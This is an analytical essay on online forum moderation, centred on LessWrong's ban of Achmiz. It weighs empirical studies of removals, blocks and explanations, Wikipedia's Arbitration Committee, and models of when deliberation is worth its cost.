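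The biggest difference may be who does the punishing. *Popular information*, the Nobel organisation's summary of Ostrom's work, reports that monitoring and enforcement work better when insiders do them. LessWrong's moderators often write and comment there, so in that sense they are insiders. But they work for Lightcone, which owns the site, and users can't dismiss them. Grimmelmann describes an owner's control over a community's software as "unappealable". In this respect the forums are more like the English commons than the self-governing Dutch ones. In the English commons, the manor's court made the rules and commoners served on its juries.

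The offences are also harder to define. Exel's officials could count sheep, but Pace's 2018 warning to Achmiz was about demanding too much explanation. Pace threatened a suspension for a repeat, but the moderators never imposed it, much like the two Indian communities that had graduated penalties in their rules but didn't enforce them. Achmiz's case therefore can't show that graduated sanctions fail on forums.

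The moderators were furthest from Ostrom's principles in how they settled disputes. She found that lasting institutions did this quickly and cheaply, but the argument over Achmiz took years. The automatic limits are quick and take little effort, but they give the user no hearing before they take effect. In Coevorden, the owner of an unbranded horse got a fine, a warning and eight days to correct the problem.

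## What do studies of moderation show about speed, severity and explanation?

Moderators of large websites have sanctioned millions of people. Researchers can look up what those people did next, but it is hard to tell whether the sanctions caused it. Moderators choose whom to punish, so sanctioned users may behave worse than others even when the sanctions work. People also tend to calm down after their angriest moments, so they might have improved without any penalty. The best studies address these problems by comparing people who behaved similarly but whom moderators treated differently by chance.

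### After a comment disappears

ChangeMyView, a discussion group on Reddit, resembles LessWrong more than most communities that researchers have studied. People post an opinion, and others try to argue them out of it. Moderators remove comments that are hostile or have no substance, whatever opinion they express. Each removal is a public warning that the user can appeal, and a third within six months leads to a temporary ban.

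Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019), in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, studied the 22,788 comments that moderators had removed by March 2018. About 40 percent of removals took more than two hours, so some users wrote another comment while the offending one was still up. The researchers compared that comment with the user's first comment after the removal. They also matched each of these users with a similar one whose removal took slightly longer, and measured how that person's comments changed over the same period. The effect of the removal is the difference between the two changes, as in the study of toxic comments on Wikipedia.

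Suppose the share of comments that break a rule falls from 15 to 8 percent after a removal, but also falls from 15 to 13 percent among people still waiting. Two points of that seven-point drop would probably have happened anyway, so the removal accounts for the other five.

In the real data, a removal made the user's next comment significantly less likely to break a rule, both in the same discussion (1,139 pairs of users) and elsewhere on the forum (775 pairs). The researchers found no clear effect on swearing or on how often users changed somebody's mind. A simpler before-and-after comparison of different users had shown improvements in both, but those users may just have calmed down.

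The method covers only one comment before and one after the removal, by people who were active enough to write again within hours. It provides no information about users who left, and people whose comments the moderators removed were somewhat more likely to leave than other members.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) covers a much larger sample over a longer period, with 412 million Facebook comments by 1.3 million American adults. Facebook's software scores comments for threats and incitement to violence. In 2022 it hid comments above one score, and immediately deleted those above a higher score and warned their writers. The study compares writers whose comments scored just above and just below the threshold for deletion. Those comments are nearly the same, so a difference in what their writers do next is probably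 due to the deletion.

The line was not perfectly sharp, because users could report comments below it and other systems spared some comments above it. The researchers therefore divided one jump by another:

effect of a deletion = change in later violations at the line / change in the chance of deletion at the line

A violation here means a comment that Facebook later hid or deleted. If crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduced later violations by 0.06 per user, each deletion would have prevented 0.12 violations. The table gives the study's actual estimates per user.

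| Days after the deletion | Violations, first offence | Comments and posts, first offence | Violations, repeat offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.12 | −4.6 | −0.11 |
| 14 | −0.14 | −5.7 | −0.16 |
| 21 | −0.20 | −4.0 (not significant) | −0.17 (not significant) |
| 28 | −0.19 | −2.0 (not significant) | −0.28 |

Users just below the deletion threshold averaged 0.23 violations and 13 comments in the first week, so a deletion roughly halved violations, but it also cut the number of comments by about a third. If the rate of violations per comment had stayed the same, writing less would have accounted for about 0.08 of the 0.12 drop in violations. The later weeks are better evidence that people changed what they wrote, because after four weeks they were posting almost as much as before and their violations were still down by 0.19.

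Hiding a comment had no clear effect on its writer. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues could measure each penalty's effect only at the score where Facebook applied it, so hiding might work better on other comments. The difference between deleting and hiding may also be due to the warning that came with a deletion, since writers can't learn much from a penalty they don't notice.

### Do harsher penalties work better?

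Facebook suspended repeat offenders for 24 hours in addition to deleting the comment. In the first week their violations fell by almost the same amount as those of first offenders, who got only the warning. This is weak evidence about suspensions, because people who have already ignored one warning may be harder to influence.

Wikipedia's moderators can temporarily block an editor from everything except the editor's own talk page. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors after their first block for offences such as personal attacks and edit warring (repeatedly undoing each other's changes). All had been on the site for at least a month and had written at least eight comments, so few can have joined only to cause trouble.

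Within six months, 30 percent of the blocked users had stopped taking part in discussions, and a third of those had stopped during the block. Moderators blocked 38.5 percent again in the same period, according to the paper's main count, although its introduction gives 18 percent.

Half of all blocks lasted a day or less. Editors with longer blocks were no less likely to offend again, but 30 percent of them had left within a month, compared with 24 percent of those with short blocks. This gap remained when the researchers accounted for how active the editors were and how long they had been on the site. However, moderators probably gave longer blocks for worse behaviour, which could hide some deterrent effect.

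The most active editors were less likely to leave during a block and more likely to offend again. Repeat offenders also tended to have long exchanges with a small circle of people. This pattern fits a persistent critic much better than a vandal, so short blocks may have the least effect on the people who give a research forum's moderators the most trouble.

Harsh treatment may lead some newcomers to write worse posts. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2015), in *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities*, examined 18 months of comments on the news site CNN, the gaming site IGN and the political site Breitbart. They matched users who had four or five of their first five posts deleted with users who had at most one deleted but whose posts were about equally good, according to a text classifier. The users who had more posts deleted wrote worse posts afterwards, though the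 effect was small (r just above 0.15).

The classifier was crude. Given one post that human raters found appropriate and one that they did not, it would distinguish the two correctly only about 70 percent of the time. Moderators may have noticed faults that it missed, in which case the deleted posts were worse from the start.

Cheng and colleagues also found that moderators became less tolerant of the users they eventually banned. In pairs of similar-quality posts from the beginning and end of such a user's time on a site, moderators were more likely to delete the later post. This pattern did not appear for users who were never banned. A moderator can reasonably give less benefit of the doubt to someone who keeps causing trouble, but a rising number of deletions is then poor evidence that the person's behavior is getting worse. This matters for decisions like Arnold's in 2023, which rested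 mostly on years of history.

Other users' votes can have a similar effect. Srinivasan and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who received poor ratings then commented more often and wrote worse, and their scores fell further than the writing seemed to warrant. LessWrong's automatic limits treat downvotes as evidence about a user, but early downvotes may help cause later ones. The limits do at least stop people from responding with a flood of comments.

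### Explanations and fairness

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil could not ask blocked editors whether they thought the block was fair, so they looked at what the editors wrote to moderators while blocked. Editors who apologised were less likely to offend again, while those who demanded to know why they had been blocked were moderately more likely to.

Moderators shortened the block for about 15 percent of users, usually by less than a day. These users were significantly more likely to stay out of trouble. Since the length of a block made no visible difference by itself, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suspect that users behaved better because they felt the moderators were reasonable. But moderators grant most appeals as an act of mercy towards people who admit their fault, and the researchers say they can't rule out that those people would have behaved better anyway.

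Many people don't understand why moderators punished them. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Only 18 percent agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37 percent did not know the reason for it. Users who had read the rules or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. This may be partly because people who read the rules first are likely to be more cooperative anyway.

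*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining a removal lowered the odds that moderators would remove the same user's posts in future. Explanations from human moderators worked no better than explanations from bots. Groups that explain their decisions may also be better run in other ways, which could account for part of the reduction.

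More recent evidence supports automation even more strongly. *Who, Why, and How* covers almost 11.8 million moderation decisions in more than 61,000 Reddit groups between 2021 and 2025. Users complied more often after a bot's decision than after a human's, and they censored themselves less. People may take a bot's decision less personally. But bots probably also handle the easy cases, such as a missing label or a forbidden link, which users can fix without changing how they argue.

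An explanation can reach people other than the offender. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, followed 5.9 million users of two large Reddit groups, r/AskReddit and r/science, for 13 months. People who had seen moderators explain a removal became more active than similar users who had not. This is some reason to explain decisions in public, which the EA Forum usually does for bans but did not do for Yarrow's limit.

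Moderators often want to explain more than they have time for. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, interviewed 26 moderators and 13 members of 13 online communities. Many moderators thought coaching users was the most meaningful part of their work, but removing harmful material left them little time for it. Before deciding on a comment, they commonly checked the writer's history and nearby discussions, and sometimes searched the web.

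The interviews were part of a project at Jigsaw, a unit of Google that makes moderation software. Jigsaw used them to design a tool in which an AI model scores comments against rules that moderators describe in ordinary language. The tool could leave moderators more time for coaching. It might work less well when the complaint is about a pattern of comments that look harmless individually, as it was with Achmiz.

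### Telling people the rules first

Moderators can also try to prevent offences. Matias tested one way to do this in a randomised trial on r/science, which then had 13.5 million subscribers (*Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*). For about a month in 2016, software randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions would have a notice at the top. The notice welcomed readers, listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes, abuse and medical advice, and mentioned that the group had 1,200 moderators.

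According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, first-time commenters who didn't see the notice had a 52.5 percent chance of following the rules. The notice raised that chance by about eight percentage points and newcomers' participation by about 70 percent, perhaps because people felt safer in a discussion that somebody was looking after.

The notice may therefore have given the moderators more work. Without it, they would remove about 48 of every 100 comments by newcomers. If the notice raised that number to 170 comments and 61 percent followed the rules, they would remove about 66. The moderators could also see which discussions had the notice, and this might have affected their judgments. Even so, random assignment makes this the strongest evidence here that a gentle measure that takes little effort can improve behaviour.

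Reminders don't work everywhere. *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges* (Celadin, Panizza and Capraro, 2024) reports an experiment in which 4,081 people saw one of several messages, some of which appealed to social norms, and then a simulated news feed. None of the messages significantly changed how people engaged with harmful posts. The r/science notice was more specific, and moderators enforced it. A vague request to be kind at the top of a LessWrong post would be more like the messages that had no significant effect.

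### How Wikipedia lost its newcomers

The English Wikipedia had 56,400 active editors in March 2007, and then the number began to fall. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) argues that the decline was partly due to how editors had responded to rapid growth, with stricter standards and with software that helped them find and undo bad edits.

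To check whether newcomers had become worse, volunteers rated the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year without knowing the date. About 80 percent of those who joined in early 2006 were trying to help, and this share stayed fairly stable afterwards. But established editors became much less welcoming to them. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of well-meaning newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 percent, and the share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent.

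Among 1,708 well-meaning newcomers, those who had an edit undone had about 40 percent lower odds of staying. The odds were lower still if the other editor had used one of the new tools, but the estimate is so imprecise that this additional drop could be very small or very large. People who joined in later years were also less likely to stay whether or not anyone undid their edits, so rejection can't fully explain why fewer newcomers stayed.

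The tools also affected whether editors replied to newcomers whose edits they had undone. By custom, a Wikipedia editor whose change has been undone should raise the matter on the article's discussion page. When newcomers did this, editors who had undone the change by hand replied 56 percent of the time in 2010. Users of Twinkle, a tool that works inside the browser, replied 53 percent of the time on average, while users of Huggle, a separate program for judging edits as fast as possible, replied only 7 percent of the time. Twinkle also saves time, so editors can decide quickly and still discuss the decision.

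Newcomers also had less say in the rules. Editors accepted 12 percent of proposed policies in 2005, but only 7 or 8 percent from 2006 on. They were particularly likely to reject newer members' changes to existing policies. In Ostrom's terms, the people most affected by the rules were losing their ability to change them.

Lax moderation can also drive newcomers away, since newcomers on Wikipedia are more likely to leave after an insult. Halfaker and colleagues add that a site can lose good contributors through thousands of small rejections that nobody thinks of as sanctions. LessWrong's public list of rejected posts doesn't show how many of the people who wrote them would have become valuable members.

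### Closing whole groups

In 2015 Reddit closed several groups that it considered abusive, including one that mocked fat people and one devoted to racism. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues followed the groups' former members. Those who remained active elsewhere on Reddit reduced their use of hate speech by at least 80 percent. Much of the behaviour seems to have depended on having a place where other people rewarded it.

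Engadget's *Reddit has become less toxic after banning hate groups* (2017) noted that some members might have taken their hatred to another site. Reddit would still have been a better place for everyone else, but the study can't show whether the internet as a whole improved. Judging any ban on one person involves the same problem. A forum's records may show calmer discussions after a critic leaves, but not the useful criticism that the person now publishes where few members will see it.

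Srinivasan and colleagues mention two other cases with mixed results. Instagram stopped showing search results for 17 tags that people used to promote eating disorders. Users then invented variants of the tags, and the material under these was more extreme. On the live-video site Twitch, spam kept increasing after moderators banned spammers, but much less than in similar periods without bans. So a ban can influence people who only see it happen, though spammers already know why they were banned.

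### How much does delay matter?

None of these studies isolates the effect of delay. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded how long each removal took, but used those times only to measure the effect of removal. A simple comparison of fast and slow removals would be misleading, because moderators presumably reach the worst comments first. A forum could learn more by waiting a day before notifying some offenders, chosen at random. Srinivasan and colleagues wonder whether a delayed notice might bring back more discouraged users.

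The best argument for acting quickly is the effect that deletions on Facebook had on other people in the discussion. In discussions with no more than 20 comments so far, a deletion reduced later violations by 0.95, from the roughly 1.5 expected without it. The reduction was almost as large when the researchers left out the person who wrote the deleted comment. Facebook acted at once, so hardly anyone had time to read the comment and reply in kind, whereas a moderator who acts the next day may find such replies already posted.

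In short discussions, deletions reduced the number of comments that followed by about 13, from about 28. They had no clear effect in longer discussions, where fewer participants may see any one comment. The lost comments may not matter in a Facebook quarrel, but moderators of a research forum would want to know what they contained.

Waiting also has drawbacks. The users whom CNN eventually banned had written an average of 264 posts over 42 days, and moderators had already deleted 124 of those posts. Cheng and colleagues used software to predict from a user's first ten posts whether that user would be banned. It was right about 74 percent of the time in a test where half of the users were later banned.

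That is not nearly accurate enough for early bans. Suppose 33 out of 1,000 newcomers will eventually be banned, which is about CNN's rate, and the software is right 74 percent of the time about both kinds of user. It will catch 24 of the 33, but also flag about 250 of the other 967. Only one in 11 of the people it flags would ever have been banned. The software was also much worse at spotting later-banned users whose posts moderators seldom deleted, finding only 41 percent of them. These users looked much like everyone else until the second half of their time on the site. Achmiz and Yarrow would presumably also have been hard to spot, since many readers found their comments valuable.

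### From comment sections to research forums

Most of the offences in these studies were easy to identify. Someone who has threatened another person or told a joke in r/science can understand the rule and follow it next time. Pace's 2018 warning to Achmiz was harder to apply, because reasonable people could disagree about whether a given comment demanded too much explanation. Users can learn from a sanction only if they can work out what to do differently, so the Facebook results give little reason to expect a day's suspension to change how someone argues.

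The studies also count a drop in violations as a success, regardless of what else people stopped writing. In the first week after a deletion, first offenders on Facebook wrote about 39 fewer comments for every violation they avoided, and most of those comments must have been harmless. This hardly matters on Facebook, but a specialist on a research forum who writes a third less for a week may leave a serious error uncorrected. The compliance these researchers report can include a good deal of what forum users would call a chilling effect.

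The findings on severity probably apply better to these forums. If longer blocks don't reform Wikipedia's editors, who at least know the rules they broke, they are unlikely to reform a critic who thinks he was right. A long ban then has to be justified by its effect on everyone else. Habryka more or less accepted this when he banned Achmiz, whom he no longer expected to change.

Explanations should matter at least as much on a research forum as on Reddit, because members expect reasons and can tell when they are bad. But a bot or template can't supply reasons when no clear rule applies, as Addison discovered with the notice about dstudioscode. Monroe was at first met with silence in 2024, while Achmiz received thousands of words. A link to two or three of the offending comments, with a sentence on each, would have been much closer to the explanations in these studies. There is no evidence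 in the research that a very long explanation works better than a short, specific one.

Small forums will find it hard to answer these questions with their own data. A forum would need about 860 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference like Wikipedia's, where 24 percent of blocked editors left in one group and 30 percent in the other. LessWrong's moderators limited just over a dozen users in April 2024. But the site also has automatic limits with thresholds much like Facebook's, so the team could pool several years of data and compare users who had just crossed a threshold with users who had just missed it. The team could check whether the limited users came back, whether readers liked their later comments better, and whether the authors they had argued with posted more.

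## Who should decide, and by what rules?

Even with better data, somebody would have to decide whether a particular critic was worth keeping. On LessWrong, the head moderator has final authority over moderation. English Wikipedia sends its hardest disputes to an elected committee. Users can also decide by voting on comments, people or the rules.

| | One head moderator | A panel or court | The users |
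|---|---|---|---|
| Usual speed | Minutes to days, if the moderator feels sure | Weeks to months | Hours for a comment, longer for a referendum |
| Who can reverse a decision | The same person | The panel, or a higher body if there is one | A later vote |
| Typical failure | A bias or blind spot that nobody corrects | Delay, and leniency towards well-connected people | Groupthink and vote fraud |

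### One accountable person

Habryka describes LessWrong's traditional arrangement as a "unilateral dictatorship". He thinks a moderator should ideally need no more than ten minutes to go from noticing a problem to posting advice or a warning. He considered setting up a court for the most serious cases. The head moderator would have appointed impartial judges with secure terms and a good deal of independence.

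He decided against it partly because judging a case like Achmiz's takes a lot of work and some understanding of how institutions go wrong, and people who could do it well have other valuable uses for their time. He also expected the judges to do a poor job. In his experience, most people on committees make little effort because they have no stake in the result, whereas his own salary and reputation depend on how well LessWrong does. He thinks organisations often like committees because a formal procedure makes a decision harder to attack. He would rather let people complain to the one person responsible, who could still change his mind during the conversation.

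The argument about effort depends on how much worse the judges would be. Suppose each of three judges reaches the right verdict with probability p, and they judge independently. The majority is then right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time, so they would do better than one head moderator who is also right 80 percent of the time. If the judges are less careful and each is right only 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time, slightly less often than the head moderator. The panel and the head moderator do equally well when each judge is right about 71 percent of the time. Judges who share the same friends and assumptions would also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a panel less useful than these figures suggest.

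A stake in the forum can also bias a judge. Habryka had argued with Achmiz for years, often about Habryka's own moderation. *Discourse Norms*, a post by someone who had moderated other communities, proposes that moderators who get into an angry, insulting argument with a user should at least withdraw from the case. A similar rule for long personal disputes would have left the decision to a colleague. But Arnold also had a long history with Achmiz, and an outsider would first have had to read about 192,000 words.

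Habryka wanted to keep some of the advantages of a court. He promised to encourage Lightcone staff who disagree with a decision to publish their views. This might expose his blind spots and would show that nobody had to support him out of fear. Before banning anyone with a substantial comment history, he would take at least a few days away from any active discussion. He began redesigning the site's moderation page so that users could find past decisions, and said he would very rarely stop people from defending themselves on the site.

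These are good practices, but nobody can make Habryka follow them. The cooling-off period was meant to prevent decisions from forming in heated threads, yet in the summer of 2025 he told Achmiz in such a thread to expect a ban within days. He then spent a long time on the announcement, but he had already told everyone the likely outcome.

Users who want a different head moderator can try to persuade Yudkowsky to give the role to someone else, or Lightcone's board to replace Habryka as chief executive. Habryka said in 2025 that the exact procedure was less clear to him than he would like. No higher body hears appeals against individual decisions, so a user who thinks a ban was wrong and can't change Habryka's mind can only try to have him replaced, which is out of proportion to almost any ban.

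### Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee

Wikipedia also began with one man in charge. Until 2004, its co-founder Jimmy Wales handled every serious dispute, and only he could ban users other than simple vandals, according to Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/History*. He then handed this job to an Arbitration Committee, and in 2007 he confirmed that it could overturn his decisions.

Wikipedia's editors elect the fifteen members of its Arbitration Committee, which Grisel (2023) describes in *Canceling Disputes*. The committee takes a case only after other attempts to settle the dispute have failed, and it rules on how editors behaved, not on what an article should say. The parties and anyone else interested submit written statements, then propose findings on a public workshop page. The arbitrators then publish a decision, with sanctions that range from a reprimand to an indefinite ban.

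In *Arbitration Committee hearing fewer cases; longer decision times*, Lord Roem (2011) calculated how long public cases took from opening to the motion to close.

| Cases closed in | Average duration |
|---|---|
| January–February 2008 | 30 days |
| September–October 2008 | 68 days |
| Middle of 2009 | 72 days |
| March–April 2010 | 33 days |
| End of 2010 | 70–80 days |

The longest case, about editors of articles on Scientology, took 169 days. That was still much shorter than the Achmiz dispute, although Grisel notes that quarrels typically last months or years before they reach the committee.

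The committee could spend so long on each case because it heard fewer of them. It opened 11 in January 2008 but only one or two a month by the middle of that year, and it accepted none between July and October 2010. An arbitrator told Lord Roem that the community now handled most simple cases, either through public discussion or through one administrator blocking a user without objection from the others. Wikipedia's slow committee process therefore depends on many quick, discretionary sanctions by other people.

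The committee's rulings don't always end disputes either. *Examining the Committee's year* (Neotarf, 2014) reports that in 2013 the committee closed ten cases, but also 35 requests to amend or clarify decisions. Habryka wants to avoid endless relitigation, which would be hard to do with a court.

### Does the committee judge fairly?

Grisel examined all 524 cases that Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee decided between February 2004 and July 2020, and interviewed 28 editors, including arbitrators and people they had sanctioned. He estimated how well connected the parties were by counting their edits to pages about Wikipedia's rules and governance, and found a median of 1,170. Editors with more of these edits tended to get lighter sanctions, leaving aside warnings and the loss of administrators' powers.

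This could simply mean that experienced editors know the rules and commit milder offences. Also, if the counts include edits made after the case, banned editors will have lower totals partly because they could no longer edit. Other research is more favourable to the committee. The legal scholars David Hoffman and Salil Mehra found in 2009 that it mostly kept to questions of conduct, and that its sanctions corresponded to the type of misconduct. A 2017 study found that editors' experience and activity had little influence on its decisions.

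The interviews are more convincing than the counts, particularly where arbitrators criticised themselves. One admitted that the committee gives longtime contributors more leeway, and another said it was very hard to decide against a large enough group. Supporters can comment before the arbitrators vote, and at least thirty editors submitted opening statements in a case about the prices of medicines. One editor the committee had sanctioned thought the arbitrators mainly wanted the fighting to stop, and that it was "easier to restrict one person rather than one hundred".

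Habryka also gave a productive member more leeway, but he said so openly and named the contributions that had earned it. A committee that wants peace might be harder on someone like Achmiz, who worked mostly alone and had annoyed many people, than on a popular author who was equally hard to deal with.

The committee punishes administrators who abuse their powers, though Grisel found that it rarely stops them from editing. Wikipedians call this the Super Mario effect, after the video game character who loses his powers but carries on as ordinary Mario.

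Wales could in theory overrule the committee until 2023, when editors voted to abolish that power. The following year the committee created a way to appeal some kinds of ban. Arbitrators face regular elections and seldom lose their seats between them. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2023) reported that when one was removed for cause that year, editors couldn't recall an earlier instance.

### Judging without a name

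Under *Some moderation team principles* (Addison and Lizka, 2025), the EA Forum's moderators may post suggestions and warnings on their own, but they should consult their colleagues before banning or restricting anyone. If they can't agree, they may have to vote and accept the result. They should also ask whether an unusual decision would make sense as a general policy. Addison and Lizka call these principles aspirational and admit that the team sometimes falls short.

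The team has a more unusual safeguard for handling vote fraud, in which one person uses several accounts to vote on the same text. A developer checks suspicious patterns and gives the moderators anonymised data, so they can decide whether to investigate further without knowing whose accounts they are. In at least two cases where some moderators had conflicts of interest, the moderators who chose the penalty didn't know who the user was. One user had apparently voted twice on the same texts more than 200 times and was banned for six months. The other had done so 12 times in one day and was banned for one month.

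One commenter recommended hiding the user's identity from the moderators even when nobody has a conflict of interest, then revealing it before they choose a sanction, presumably so they could consider the user's record. Hiding names would address the favouritism that Grisel's interviewees described.

Hiding names works best when the evidence is a count. It would work less well in Achmiz's case, because regular readers would recognise his comments without his name and the complaint against him was about years of behaviour. Moderators could still hide names for part of such a case. They could mix a sample of the critic's comments with similar ones by other people, and ask someone from outside the forum which ones needed a moderator's attention.

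### Leaving it to the users

Users already make many decisions by voting, and Wikipedia's editors also elect their administrators. Habryka argued in 2025 that persuasion wasn't enough to protect a forum's culture, because he would have to convince every person who was harming the site. Davis replied that healthy cultures grow out of how their members interact, not the will of a dictator. If authors didn't know they could ban commenters from their posts, for instance, telling them would change the culture without a new policy.

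A majority can also cause the harm. *Discourse Norms* describes moderators who protect the local hierarchy by acting against a newcomer whose unusual ideas drew unkind replies. It argues that voting often makes this worse, and blames the decline of the old LessWrong on popular but nitpicking standards that drove away the site's best authors. One person also distorted the old site's votes by using multiple accounts. A commenter objected that moderators can't easily tell a confused newcomer from a crank, or a bully from someone defending a norm.

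The users who decide may not be typical either. *Conflict and Control*, which covers 1,483 cases proposed to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee from 2004 to 2023, found that participants were far more experienced than the average editor. Whether the committee agreed to hear a case was also associated with the filer's standing. That may partly be because experienced editors write better requests, but a newcomer's good complaint might still be turned down because of who filed it.

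### Rules or judgement

Whoever decides can apply fixed rules or judge each case separately. With a fixed rule, such as a cap of three comments a day, users know beforehand what will get them into trouble, and they can show when a moderator has misapplied it. But they can stay just within the rule. Arnold wrote in 2023 that LessWrong's default rules suited people who broke them by accident on a bad day. He thought such rules worked poorly with determined users like Achmiz and Sabien. Judging each case separately can deal with such users, but it gives anyone who disagrees with a decision little basis for an appeal.

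Clear rules are also hard to write. *Discourse Norms* says in a footnote that forums should ban "Nazis and the like" outright. Commenters spent much of the discussion asking whom that covered, and one feared that moderators could stretch it to include a respected member's research on genetics. The writer replied that any competent moderator could tell the difference. That may be right, but the rule then depends on the moderator's judgement again.

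Davis argued in 2023 that moderators who aim at good results can't offer the benefits of the rule of law, however sincere they are. The argument draws on an essay by Yudkowsky, who thinks laws should give people a predictable environment where they can pursue their own aims. A good citizen of a free country pays taxes and commits no crimes, but doesn't have to share the government's idea of a good life. As Davis put it, "the law is not an optimizer". In a ruling, Arnold had asked two users to stop pushing for their own ideals of the forum, which is much more than asking them to obey rules.

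Bloom, a member of LessWrong's team, had suggested that moderators were accountable to a general art of good discussion, since users could tell them when they had misunderstood it. Davis replied that no such art determines how polite people should be, so users would be appealing to the moderators' own opinions. Davis also asked how moderators could dismiss a complaint as invalid without a neutral rule to test it against, and compared them to a landlord who restricts Jewish tenants to attract antisemitic ones. The comparison is unfair, because people complained about Achmiz's conduct, not his identity. But the question is a good one, because a forum that acts on complaints without a standard will end up favouring whoever complains most.

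One defender of the team thought a forum should put some limits on its moderators but aim for a lower standard of justice than a country. The defender saw American companies, which can often dismiss people who have done nothing clearly wrong, as a closer model. Another user objected that company cultures are bad for finding the truth. The defender offered Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, as a counterexample. The user replied that Bell Labs had been productive because its researchers were shielded from ordinary company politics.

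Habryka defends relying on moderators' judgement mainly on practical grounds. Moderators rarely have time to explain how a comment's wording creates a hostile undertone, so he thinks they need the authority to "police the vibe of your comments" without fully explaining why. He told Davis in 2025 that LessWrong needed someone with taste who trusted their own judgement, and that the people who mattered most to the site broadly agreed.

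Davis is right that sincerity does little to limit power, and Habryka is right that some harmful behaviour is hard to define. But moderators can sometimes set a rule about how much people comment instead of judging their style. No sensible rule could ban asking for examples, but moderators can cap the number of comments per thread, and anyone can check whether they have applied the cap fairly.

Habryka hopes that a record of past decisions will make his judgement more predictable. In a legal system, precedents constrain judges partly because a higher court can overturn a ruling that ignores them. On LessWrong, Habryka both sets the precedents and decides whether to follow them, so Sting could do little but protest when Habryka unlisted a question that the announcement seemed to permit. A panel doesn't guarantee the rule of law either. One prominent arbitrator told Grisel that Wikipedia's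 committee resembled "a field court martial with a huge amount of discretion".

### Leaving and complaining

How much procedure a forum owes its users depends partly on what they lose if it treats them badly. Habryka is comfortable governing LessWrong with few checks because anyone can stop using it, and he told readers that leaving "probably isn't that big of a deal". He asked people who leave to announce it publicly so that he and others can see how much support the site has lost.

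The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of protection in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Managers can tell from exit that something is wrong, but not what. Exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. In one of his examples, Nigeria's railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries, because the customers most likely to demand improvements had switched to lorries.

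Yudkowsky's case for strict moderators relies on much the same mechanism. But strict moderators can drive out the members who would have pointed out their mistakes. Habryka's request for public farewells helps a little, although the member has already decided to leave by then.

Leaving is also harder if everyone else stays in one place. In *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016), Salamon argued that people working on difficult problems, including the risks from AI, needed a shared conversation in which they could build on each other's arguments, use common terms and expect others to answer serious objections or take them into account. If they wrote on scattered blogs instead, many objections would go unnoticed.

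Habryka agreed with Salamon when he planned the new LessWrong, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that leaving is no great loss. The better the site becomes as a single place for conversation, the more a critic loses by going elsewhere. He acknowledges in the same announcement that a ban affects people's ability to take part in the wider rationality community. That summer Davis, who had been on the site for fifteen years, told Habryka that an inhospitable LessWrong would be a huge problem for his own life's work. Habryka was sorry, but answered that not everyone can share the same space, and pointed to another forum with similar members and looser moderation.

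Being able to leave a forum gives the least protection to people with the least influence. A well-known researcher can publish anywhere and still get replies, but a newcomer who leaves LessWrong also gives up the usual route into the Alignment Forum.

The media scholar Nathan Schneider criticises owner-run communities more generally in *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life* (2021). He calls their usual government "implicit feudalism", because the software gives founders and administrators nearly absolute power by default, and members who disagree can do little except plead or leave. He traces this pattern to early bulletin boards, which ran on computers their operators owned. Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that he might accept strong moderators because he had grown up with such operators and took it for granted that people who disliked an operator should leave. Schneider thinks software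 could just as well support elections, juries and other forms of self-government.

LessWrong's users voted to move to the new platform, which also meant accepting Habryka as head administrator. A vote every few years on whether to keep the head moderator would give them some say without asking them to judge individual bans. The team would have to choose who could vote. Weighting votes by karma would favour established members, while giving every account one vote would encourage people to open more accounts.

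## When does careful deliberation cost more than a quick mistake?

Forum moderators also have to decide how long to spend on each decision. Courts face the same problem, because a longer trial costs more but is less likely to end in a mistake. *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (Posner, 1973) argues that legal procedure should minimise the sum of error costs and direct costs. Error costs are the losses from wrong decisions, which Posner estimates by multiplying the chance of a mistake by the loss it would cause. Direct costs, which other writers call decision costs, are mainly the time of judges, lawyers and the parties. On this view, nobody should spend another dollar on procedure to prevent 99 cents' worth of error.

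The US Supreme Court used a similar test in 1976, when it considered whether the government must hold a hearing before it stops someone's disability benefits. The court said judges should weigh what the person stands to lose, how far extra safeguards would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what those safeguards would cost the government.

### A simple model

Suppose a moderator is inclined to ban someone at once but could investigate first. Investigating is worth its cost if:

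(p₀ − p₁) × L > h × t + c

- p₀ is the chance that an immediate ban would be wrongful.
- p₁ is the chance that the moderators will investigate and still impose a wrongful ban.
- L is the loss from a wrongful ban, including the contributions the forum would miss.
- h is the harm the moderators expect per month while they investigate, allowing for the chance that the user does none.
- t is the length of the investigation in months.
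- c is the time that moderators and others spend on it.

L, h and c have to be in the same unit, and hours of people's time will do.

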